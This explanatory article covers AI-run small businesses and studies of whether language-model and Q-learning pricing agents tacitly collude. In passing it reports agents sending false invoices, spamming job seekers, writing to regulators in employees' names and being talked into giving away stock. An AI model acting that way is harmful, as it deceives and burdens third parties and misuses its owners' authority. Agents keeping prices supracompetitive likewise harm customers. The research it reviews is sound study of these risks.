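# Many small AI-run businesses chasing short-term profit: effects on the markets they share

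## What is a small AI-run business, and what is it told to maximise?

In an AI-run business, an AI agent sets prices, orders stock and deals with customers without a person approving each decision. The agent is a program built around a large language model, with access to tools such as email, a web browser and a bank card. It acts for an owner, the person or firm whose money is at stake, whom economists call the principal. Since 2025 a few companies have put agents in charge of vending machines, a gift shop, a café and a string of small websites, nearly always telling them in some form to make money. One such business matters mainly to its owner, but when several sell similar goods to the same customers, they form a market, and their decisions together determine what those customers pay and what they can buy. Markets of self-interested sellers often serve customers well and sometimes serve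 them badly, depending largely on how the sellers react to one another.

### How the first ones have fared

The earliest well-documented case was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month in 2025, as Anthropic describes in *Project Vend*. They told the agent that its task was to "generate profits" and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search for suppliers, keep notes, chat with customers and change prices at the checkout.

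The agent lost money, in large part because of its pricing. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to demand only once, on a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up about 99% of its customers, then announced that it would abolish discount codes, but brought them back within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

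Newer models seem to have done better at the same job. By the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, told Fortune (2026) that he doubts humans could do much better. But Andon Labs has a product to sell, and another vending machine, for which it had handled the hardware and software, went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

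Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is a harder test because it has rent and staff. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a store and make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna chose the stock (books, candles, prints, games), set the prices and picked the staff. *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) reports that after roughly four months just under $62,000 remained, and that the shop had taken about $25,000 from 800 items and spent about $26,000 on AI computing. That is about $31 of revenue and $32 of computing per item, before rent, wages or the cost of the goods. Luna had at first planned to have no price tags and make customers phone it to ask for prices. The staff overruled it and labelled the goods, but Luna still set the prices, including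 $48 for a book whose own label listed $25.

How far Luna runs the store is debatable. It dismissed an employee for lateness in August, after Andon Labs prompted it to look up an attendance policy that it had written and lost track of. Humans then reviewed and carried out the decision. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought that the people behind the project had led the agent to the dismissal. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and described the AI as holding a checklist. Luna appears to have more real authority over prices and stock, which matter most for competition between shops, than over staff.

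Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, began well, taking 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona sold one customer 300 vouchers for free coffee for $952, and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after the firm. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days computing cost as much as the café took in, or more. Curiosity may explain some of the early trade. The San Francisco shop's agent wrote that "the novelty brings people in once" in *On Running a Real Business*, a post from its thirteenth day.

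In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the software behind these businesses, to other owners. Access is so far limited to a research preview with a waitlist. The company wants experiments in far more trades than it could manage alone. According to technews's summary, it also concedes that large numbers of unattended autonomous businesses would mean more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first.

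The biggest trial on Pion so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. Three models each started five real businesses, mostly small websites selling things like permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 of capital, 77 hours and no human help. The fifteen businesses made twelve sales in total, and every business lost money. Their combined loss was $2,742, excluding computing costs.

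With eight shorter trials by another company, Bottleneck Labs, the cases described here total 27, of which 23 ran for less than four days. The true number is larger by an unknown amount, because this count leaves out Pion's outside users and the customers of competing suppliers. One such supplier is the start-up in Y Combinator's *Naïve*, a company profile that advertises AI employees able to run an existing business or a new one. The accounts mostly describe single agents losing their owners' money and hardly ever describe agents competing with each other, so much of the evidence on shared markets comes from laboratories and older pricing software.

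### One figure to maximise, and little profit on each sale

The phrase "narrow margin objective" can mean that the owner has reduced the goal to a single profit figure, or that the business keeps little of its price after costs. A corner shop with an AI manager may well have both a narrow goal and a narrow margin, but the two cause different problems.

The instructions in these trials are short. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that Bottleneck Labs put in charge of a working phone app and told to grow the business "as much as possible, now". After 24 hours it had brought in no new revenue and lost $447. The company then gave seven agents $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that one agent sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, which the company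 voided, and another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and bombarded them with emails. Economists call this kind of effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone who had no say in it. The job seekers' wasted time did not count against the money the agent was told to maximise. Andon Labs addressed some of these effects in the rules for its fifteen businesses, which banned cold outreach and required easy refunds.

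An agent told to maximise a single figure also needs to know when that figure will be measured. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending business, the score is the bank balance after a year. In the fifteen-business trial, it was profit after 77 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales, because it had calculated that doing nothing paid best. Andon Labs commented, as reported in 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), that the model had reached this conclusion more out of pessimism than from data, though the pessimism was not unreasonable given how the other ten businesses did. Advertising is mostly a cost over three days but might make a firm successful over three years, and an owner who says only "make a profit" has not told the agent which period to plan for.

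Agents are unlikely to stay as soft as the one in Anthropic's office. Petersson, quoted by Barmann, has said that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals".

When a shop's margin is thin, a small change in price causes a large change in profit. Suppose a shop sells 100 items at $1 each and pays 95 cents for each, making a profit of $5. If it raises the price by 1% and still sells 100 items, its profit rises by 20%, to $6. In general, if sales stay the same, the percentage gain in profit is the percentage rise in price divided by the margin, so the same 1% rise would add only 2% to the profit of a shop with a 50% margin. At the first shop, a 1% price cut reduces profit by a fifth, and the shop must sell 125 items to make $5 again. With a 25% staff discount, it loses 20 cents on each discounted item.

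The price rise increases profit only if the shop keeps enough of its sales. At $1.01 it earns 6 cents per item, so it can lose 16 of its 100 sales and still come out slightly ahead. This assumes that all $95 of its costs fall in proportion to sales. If $35 of that is rent and wages, which stay the same when sales fall, the shop can lose only about 2.4% of its sales before the rise lowers its profit. Small shops, including Andon Market, tend to have fixed costs like these, so overestimating or underestimating how many sales they will lose is expensive for them.

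A higher percentage margin can mean a lower profit, though some owners may set margin as the target because they think the two are equivalent. Suppose a café makes coffee for $1 a cup. At $2.50 it sells 100 cups a day and earns $150, a margin of 60%. At $4 it sells 30 cups and earns $90, a margin of 75%. An agent scored on margin would choose $4, and the owner would earn $60 a day less. The agent would also stop selling sandwiches that cost $6 and sell for $8, because dropping them raises the average margin, even though each one sold adds $2 of profit.

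### Rivals and the next period

So far the shop has had no competitors. Under price competition, each seller posts a price and customers choose among the sellers, so the best price for one shop depends on what the others charge. At the competitive price, which economists call the one-period Nash price, no seller can gain by changing only its own price. This price is usually somewhat above cost, because each shop has some customers who like it best or live nearest. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, and is what a single owner of all the shops would charge. Any price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive.

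Sellers that explicitly agree to keep prices high form a cartel. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing. Each keeps its price high because it expects the others to cut theirs if it does.

The gain from raising prices on a thin margin also depends on what rivals do. A shop already at the competitive price gains nothing by raising its price alone, since by definition the profit it loses with departing customers cancels the extra profit on its remaining sales. If every shop raises its price at once, each loses far fewer sales because customers have no cheaper shop to go to. A joint rise of 1% can then increase each shop's profit by close to the full 20%.

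Whether sellers undercut each other depends on how much they value future profit. The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight a seller gives to next period's profit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next week counts as 90 cents today, and a dollar the week after counts as 81 cents. A seller with a factor near 0 gives little weight to future profit. At exactly 0, it counts only the current period's profit, and economists call it myopic. None of the shop instructions quoted above specifies a discount factor, so the model, or the way its owner scores it, sets one by default.

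Per-owner alignment means that an agent does what its own owner wants, whatever the effect on others. An agent that helps to keep prices high may be perfectly aligned in this sense, even though the high price is an externality for customers. After the office shop, Anthropic raised a different worry, that agents built on similar models might "go wrong for similar reasons". Separately owned agents follow correlated strategies when they make the same choice because they share a model, a tool, data or a signal. They can do so without taking notice of one another.

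### The standard test market

Most laboratory experiments on these questions use the same small artificial market, or a close relative of it. Four economists, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, introduced it in 2020 with two sellers, to study simple learning software, and other researchers later put language models into it. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes a version with four sellers. In every period each seller names a price, all at the same moment, and a formula divides the customers among them:

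qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [ exp((a − p₁)/μ) + … + exp((a − p₄)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

Here qᵢ is the share of customers who buy from seller i, pᵢ is that seller's price, and exp is the exponential function. Each product gets a score that rises with its quality a and falls with its price. Buying nothing, the "outside option", also gets a score. Each seller's share is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. Quality is 2 for every product, and the outside option's value a₀ is 0. The smaller the differentiation parameter μ, the more readily customers leave for a cheaper rival. Here μ is 0.25, so a price rise of 0.10 cuts a seller's score by about a third. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so profit per period is (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ.

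Lee computed the two benchmarks for four identical sellers.

| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Share of customers per seller | 24.6% | 19.1% |
| Share of customers who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% |
| Profit per seller | 0.0815 | 0.2011 |

From the left column to the right, each seller's profit rises from about 0.08 to 0.20. Prices rise by half, and nearly a quarter of customers buy nothing. With only two sellers, the benchmarks are closer together, at about 1.47 and 1.93.

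The collusion index is the average profit per seller minus the competitive profit, divided by the gap between monopoly and competitive profit, so 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly. If sellers earn 0.14 each, the index is (0.14 − 0.0815) ÷ (0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.49. In Lee's four-seller markets, language models have ended up with an index anywhere from 0 to roughly 0.8.

The index measures profit, so it can be high even when no one conspires. Suppose each of the four owners tells its agent only to keep a 50% margin. With a cost of 1, all four charge 2.00 and each earns 0.20. The index is then 0.99, almost the level of a cartel, although no agent has looked at a rival's price. The same order hurts an owner who gives it alone. If the other three sellers charge 1.33, that owner's shop keeps about 2% of the customers and its profit falls to roughly 0.02, about a quarter of what it would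 have earned at the competitive price.

The index can also be misleadingly low. If all four sellers charge 3.00, so many customers buy nothing that each seller earns only 0.03. The index is then about −0.40, lower than under full competition, even though the price is more than twice the competitive one. For this reason, Lee also reports an index based on prices.

The market leaves out most of what went wrong in the real shops. No seller runs out of stock, pays rent, sends a false invoice or orders eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Margins are not thin either, at about 25% of the price even under competition. The market does keep the one-figure goal, since Lee's agents are told to maximise "cumulative profit over the long run", and the trade-off between a seller's profit today and its rivals' response tomorrow. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price, a myopic seller would cut its price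 to 1.50, because that raises its profit for the period from 0.20 to 0.34. Profit for each of the other three would fall to 0.08.

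## Do sellers with short horizons compete prices down?

In theory, sellers with short enough horizons do compete prices down. Prices in a market of myopic sellers drift down to the competitive level, while more patient sellers may keep prices higher because a cut would set off a price war. Simple algebra shows that small shops that can change their prices every day need to give later profit very little weight to sustain the higher price.

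### The condition for holding a high price

Suppose all the sellers charge the same high price, and each expects the others to keep charging it until someone undercuts. After that, they all drop to the competitive price for good. Economists call this plan a grim trigger. The threat is believable because, once everyone charges the competitive price, no seller gains by changing its price.

Let H be a seller's profit per period while everyone holds the high price, U its profit in the one period when it undercuts the others, and N its profit at the competitive price. The discount factor is δ. A seller that holds its price forever earns a stream of profit worth

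H + δH + δ²H + … = H ÷ (1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts earns U once and N from then on:

U + δN + δ²N + … = U + δN ÷ (1 − δ)

Holding is at least as good as undercutting when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (U − H) ÷ (U − N)

The fraction divides today's gain from undercutting by the sum of that gain and H − N, the profit the seller loses in each period of the price war.

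In the standard market with four sellers, each seller earns 0.201 per period at the monopoly price (H) and 0.081 per period after an undercut (N). The most profitable undercut, to a price of about 1.60, earns 0.355 in the first period. Undercutting therefore gains the seller 0.154 today but costs it 0.120 in every later period, so the threshold discount factor is 0.154 ÷ (0.154 + 0.120), or about 0.56. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later losses are worth 0.12 today, which is less than the gain, so the seller undercuts. With a factor of 0.6 they are worth 0.18, and the seller keeps the monopoly price.

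The same calculation for other numbers of sellers gives the following thresholds. The last column is for identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes every customer.

| Sellers | Profit at monopoly price (H) | Profit from best undercut (U) | Profit at competitive price (N) | Threshold | Threshold, identical goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.337 | 0.412 | 0.223 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.374 | 0.120 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
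| 4 | 0.201 | 0.355 | 0.081 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.169 | 0.343 | 0.062 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.028 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The threshold rises with the number of sellers because each has a smaller share of the monopoly profit to protect and more of its rivals' customers to win. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, shows that the threshold is 1 − 1/n for n sellers of identical goods.

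These thresholds are for the monopoly price, and a lower price is easier to sustain. Four sellers charging 1.60, 20% above the competitive price, need a discount factor of only about 0.26. Sellers too impatient to sustain the monopoly price may still keep prices above the competitive level.

The general result behind this is called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If sellers are patient enough, repeated competition can settle at almost any set of average profits that they could actually earn together and that gives each seller at least what it could secure on its own. The possible outcomes include the monopoly price and, however patient the sellers are, the competitive price. A discount factor above the threshold means only that a high price can last once the sellers have reached it. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory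 does not predict which outcome a particular industry will reach.

### How short is short?

A discount factor can also represent the chance that the market will continue for another period. A seller with a factor of 0.56 then expects about 2.3 periods of trade, including the current one. If shops set prices daily, an agent that expects to trade for a month has a factor of about 0.97, which is well above the threshold for ten sellers and also above the roughly 0.92 that fifty sellers would need in the standard market.

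So how often rivals can react within a seller's horizon matters more than the horizon's length in days. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, two shops that sell identical goods and reprice every day can hold a high price if their daily discount factor is at least 0.5. If they reprice only once a week, they need a daily factor of about 0.91, because a shop that undercuts gets extra sales for seven days before the other can respond. An AI agent can reprice far more often than a human shopkeeper, so an owner who is impatient by human standards may well have an agent patient enough to sustain a high price.

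New sellers make high prices harder to sustain. Suppose that in each period a newcomer enters with probability μ and sells at cost for that period. With two established sellers and identical goods, the threshold becomes 1 ÷ (2 − μ), according to Ivaldi and colleagues, so a 50% chance of entry raises it from 0.50 to 0.67. The established sellers have less to lose from a price war if a newcomer is likely to wipe out their profit anyway. Entry should help customers most where starting a business is cheap, as with the $1,000 websites in Andon Labs' trial, and less where it requires a three-year lease.

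### A direct test with language models

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language-model sellers with different horizons compete in the standard market. Patient sellers had a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic ones had 0. Most sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each prompt included the unit cost, the discount factor, the seller's own latest plan, and up to 100 past rounds of prices and results, but not the demand formula. The researchers ran each condition ten times. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

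| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 by | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic | 1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
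| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | never |

The price of 1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers. The average for the five sellers, whose prices never settled, uses the lowest price in the final round.

In the first two rows, only the myopic pairs competed, which fits the theory well. A price rise of 22% is enough to give the two patient sellers a collusion index of roughly 0.9.

By the threshold argument, the mixed pair should have ended up at the competitive price, since a seller with a discount factor of 0 never gives up profit now to earn more later. Keppo and colleagues stress that the myopic seller brought prices down from 22% above the competitive level to 10%, but the argument doesn't explain the remaining 10%. A patient seller might keep prices up even though its rival cannot be deterred, because the higher its own price, the higher the price that is most profitable for the myopic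 seller. On the standard market, a fully patient seller that understands this does best at about 1.64, and its myopic rival's best reply is about 1.55, which puts the average 8% above the competitive price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. At those prices both earn more than under competition, and the myopic seller earns more than the patient one. If this explanation is right, one patient seller can lead a myopic rival to charge more too, without any threat of a price war.

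Hiding one seller's prices from the other lowered prices even more than making one seller myopic. Keppo and colleagues had predicted a fall, because a seller that may not notice an undercut is less able to deter one. If the rival notices with probability ρ, the threshold discount factor becomes (U − H) ÷ [(U − H) + ρ(H − N)]. For two sellers, the threshold rises from 0.39 when the rival always notices to 0.56 when it notices half the time. But even if the rival noticed only one undercut in twenty, the threshold would be about 0.93, still below these sellers' discount factor of 0.95. So weaker deterrence is probably not the main reason for the fall. In the run they describe, the seller without data settled at 1.60 and did not follow when its rival tried higher prices, which it could not see. The rival then gave up and undercut it at 1.55, so the two seem never to have reached a high price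 that they needed to defend.

Keppo and colleagues used a competitive price of 1.47 for every number of sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added, to 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Against these benchmarks, prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level, rather than the 36%, 11% and 3% that the 1.47 benchmark gives. Prices fell as the number of sellers rose from three to five, but even with five sellers they remained above the competitive level after 1,000 rounds.

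Prices were higher with three sellers than with two, which is odd. One possible reason is that the monopoly price rises with the number of sellers, and for three it is exactly 2.00, the price they settled on. The gain from colluding is also largest with three sellers. Each seller's profit at the monopoly price exceeds its competitive profit by 0.130, compared with 0.115 for two sellers and 0.120 for four. Alternatively, the agents may have favored 2.00 because it is a round number. A rerun with a unit cost of, say, 1.07 could tell these explanations apart, because the monopoly price for three sellers would no longer be round.

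The threshold argument does not predict the fall from three sellers to five either. Five sellers need a discount factor of 0.62 to sustain the monopoly price, and all of these sellers had one of 0.95, so they could have sustained that price if they had found it. The reasons the agents wrote alongside their prices suggest that they had trouble finding it. Sellers in markets of three wrote about matching each other at 2.00, while those in markets of five wrote about the risk of being undercut. Having many sellers protected customers here because the sellers could not settle on a price, and better models might be able to.

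A difference in model size did not help customers. When one of two patient sellers used a 14-billion-parameter model, less than half the size of the other's, they took more than twice as long to settle on prices but charged almost as much. The seller with the larger model held its price at about 1.82 while the other tried different prices and eventually followed. Lee likewise found that mixing models from different vendors does not by itself make a market more competitive.

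Prices came close to the competitive level when the sellers used different kinds of software. Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with a Q-learning program, an older, simpler kind of software that learns by trial and error which prices earn the most. Prices never settled, and the lowest price in the last round averaged only 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% when it was still learning. The language model kept trying to hold a stable price, while the Q-learning program kept changing its own.

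### When the model changes

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. They conclude that the pattern is the same, which is true of the direction of the effects but not of the price levels. Patient pairs charged 57% more than the competitive price, mixed pairs 36% more, pairs with unequal data 42% more, and myopic pairs 29% less. The mixed pairs' average price of 2.00 was above the monopoly price for two sellers, so having one myopic seller did not protect customers in that market.

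The patient pairs did not serve their owners well either. At their average price of 2.31, so many customers buy nothing that each seller earns only about 0.24, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 at the monopoly price. Two sellers charging 2.00 would each earn 0.33. Making one agent myopic may therefore have raised the owners' combined profit by bringing prices down towards the monopoly level.

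The myopic pairs instead priced too low. They charged about 1.05 for a product that costs 1 to supply, and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. Even with its rival still at 1.05, a seller would have maximised its profit for the current round by charging about 1.33, which would have more than tripled its earnings. When told to consider only the current round, GPT-5-mini seems to have cut prices by default instead of calculating the most profitable price.

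An instruction to avoid collusion had a similar effect, bringing patient pairs down from 2.31 to 1.04 and pairs with unequal data to 1.44. Keppo and colleagues doubt that firms would want to give such an instruction, which is understandable given the drop to 1.04.

### The horizon in the prompt and the horizon in the model

In these experiments a discount factor is a number in a prompt, and an agent may not act on it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tried gentler wording, telling both sellers in a two-seller market that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price was 1.685 with this sentence and 1.689 without it. Concern about price wars was also 1.8 times as likely to appear in the agents' plans, perhaps because mentioning the future made the agents attend to it, even though the sentence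 favored earlier profit.

This is consistent with the results for myopic sellers. A seller with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit but is still patient enough to hold a monopoly price. But owners are more likely to write a sentence like the one Fish and colleagues used than to specify a discount factor of 0, and that sentence did not change prices.

Language models may be more patient than people when they aren't given a time horizon. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested several models on a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The answers give a discount rate, k, such that $100 paid after D days is worth $100 ÷ (1 + kD) today. The rate was 0.0016 for both Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people. At those rates, $100 in a month is worth about $95 today to the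 two models and $72 to people. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how a model would price coffee, but these give no reason to expect an agent with no stated horizon to act myopically.

Developers can also set the horizon during training by choosing a discount factor, which determines how much of the later profit to credit to each decision. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a very small language model to set prices against a rival that undercuts. They then paired the model with a copy of itself and measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The pair scored 1.16 in the first run with a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.05 with a factor of 0.

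The effect is large, but it depended on the training partner. When the model trained against copies of itself, it priced near the competitive level with either discount factor, scoring 0.06 and 0.00. When it trained with a factor of 0.9 against a rival that copied its last price, it scored 1.17 but never learned to punish undercutting, so a seller could have undercut it and profited. High prices can therefore arise without a grim trigger, and some simpler learning programs reach them with no weight on the future.

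In theory, a fixed closing date should be the most reliable way to make sellers compete on price. In the last period, sellers have no future profits to protect, so they all undercut each other. Because they can foresee this, the threat of punishment in the last period doesn't deter them from undercutting in the period before. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier period, back to the first. It would apply to a contest like the 77-hour trial if the businesses sold to the same customers.

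Language models differ widely in how much they cooperate as a game nears its end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better still by defecting. Sellers face the same choice between holding a high price and undercutting it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, whereas people typically do so 10 to 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round, but never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all.

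Models also differ in how they respond to an uncertain ending. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which the chance of a game ending after each round was set at 10%, 25% or, in a further test, 75%. Gemini became less forgiving at 25% and defected every time at 75%, as theory predicts. OpenAI's models became more forgiving between 10% and 25%. A forgiving shop would raise its price again after a rival undercut it, so the more forgiving model may well be worse for customers.

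## Can simple learning software reach high prices by itself?

Simple learning software can reach high prices by itself in simulations, and economists disagree about why. In the best-known experiment, two copies of a trial-and-error program earned most of the extra profit a cartel would earn, although they could not communicate and had not been programmed to collude. But they took hundreds of thousands of periods to reach that result, and many other learning programs end up at the competitive price. A small shop never runs for that long, so the prices its customers pay depend more on what the software does early on than on where it would finally settle.

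### How Q-learning works

The Q-learning program that Keppo and colleagues paired with a language model keeps a table of estimates. The table has a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each price the program can charge. In most pricing experiments, the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last period. Each cell holds a number, Q, which estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and the best-looking prices afterwards. After each period the program updates only the cell it has just used:

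new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this period + δ × highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate α sets how far one new result moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. To make the rule easier to follow, *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduces the standard two-seller market to two prices, the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. A seller then earns the following profit per period:

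| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

The program starts with the estimates that would be right if its rival chose prices at random. With a discount factor of 0.95, these are 4.555 for the high price and 5.908 for the low one. If the program and its rival both happen to choose the high price, and α is 0.15, the program's new estimate for the high price is 0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × (0.338 + 0.95 × 5.908), or 4.764. This is still well below the estimate of 5.908 for the low price, so the program will go back to the low price unless it is experimenting. Programs of this kind experiment by sometimes picking a price at random, which they do less often as time passes.

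### The 2020 experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two such programs compete in the standard market. Each program could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, so its table had 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95. A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation.

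The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across these combinations. With settings in the middle of the range, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle.

To find out why neither program cut its price, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to undercut for a single period and then let both set their own prices again. The rival cut its price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutting seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. None of the programs learned a grim trigger, which punishes any price cut with permanently low prices. With so much random experimentation, one of them would soon have set it off by accident and trapped both in a price war.

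The researchers then varied the market.

| Market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, discount factor 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Two sellers, discount factor 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Two sellers, identical goods | above 0.77 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

At a discount factor of 0.35, just under the threshold for two sellers, the index was still 0.16, but up to 0.12 of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next available one. So impatient programs competed, as theory predicts. Oddly, the index rose a little when the discount factor fell further. Calvano and colleagues suspect that very impatient programs overwrite old information too quickly to learn well.

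Adding sellers helped customers, but partly because it made learning harder for the software. The table grew to about 50,000 cells with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of experimentation stayed the same. When three sellers experimented more, the index rose back to about 0.75.

### Did the programs learn to threaten each other?

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, and so to collude. Den Boer and colleagues disagreed. In 1,000 runs of their two-price market, about 43% of seller pairs learned strategies that reward the high price and punish a cut, and about 4% always charged the low price. In the other 53%, at least one seller could have earned more by changing strategy. Yet both sellers charged the high price about three-quarters of the time, so the threat of punishment cannot account for all of the high prices.

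They also showed that the forced price cut is an unreliable test. Suppose sellers A and B both charge the high price, except in the period after A alone undercuts, when both charge the low price. If a researcher forces A to undercut, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A loses money, just as if B had punished it. But B could undercut A in every period without any reaction and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338, so the price stays high only because B doesn't try this.

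This objection to the test is fair, but Calvano and colleagues had also checked how much profit their programs were missing. Seller B gives up about 8% of the profit it could earn, while the programs in their main experiment gave up an average of 0.2%. In about half the sessions, neither program could have done better against the other's strategy. If a seller charges well above the competitive price and still has almost nothing to gain by changing, its rival's reactions must be making undercutting unprofitable. Threats therefore probably explain many of the high prices in the 15-price market, though not all.

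Other researchers put more weight on poor exploration. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated programs that operate batteries and found that the programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They argue that such results could come from imperfect exploration rather than from the programs being too sophisticated. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among programs that had no memory or were myopic, so the threat of punishment cannot explain those prices.

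### How a seller can overprice by mistake

Two shops in the two-price market can get stuck at the high price without any threat. Suppose each shop keeps an estimate of the profit from each price, charges the price with the higher estimate, and then moves that estimate halfway towards the profit it just earned. It ignores its rival's price and its own future profit. Both estimates start at 0.400, which is more than either price can earn, so that the shop will try both. Both shops happen to start with the low price.

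| Period | Both shops charge | Each earns | Estimate for 1.93 | Estimate for 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.400 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.369 | 0.311 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.353 | 0.311 |
| Much later | 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.311 |

From the second period on, both shops charge the monopoly price. Either could earn 0.368 by undercutting the other, but each estimates that the low price earns only 0.311, because the one time it charged that price, its rival did too. Neither shop tries the low price again, so neither corrects its estimate.

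Hansen, Misra and Pai studied this kind of coupling in 2021, using identical programs that do not randomise and therefore experiment at the same time. In the example, a single random trial breaks the coupling. If one shop tries the low price alone, it earns 0.368 and its rival 0.118, and after about a dozen more periods both charge the low price permanently. But a little randomness does not always help. Banchio and Mantegazza showed that programs updating one price at a time can keep switching between the high and the low price if they explore too little.

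In *Algorithmic collusion*, a reply to their critics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) compared the two ways of exploring. Their sellers offered identical goods, which cost 1 to supply, to customers who would pay up to 2. When programs without memory started with high estimates and never experimented at random, as in the example above, they settled on prices well above cost. With enough random experimentation, they almost always charged 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, as did programs that remembered the last period but had a discount factor close to 0. Short horizons therefore lead to competitive prices only if the sellers have explored enough to learn that undercutting is profitable.

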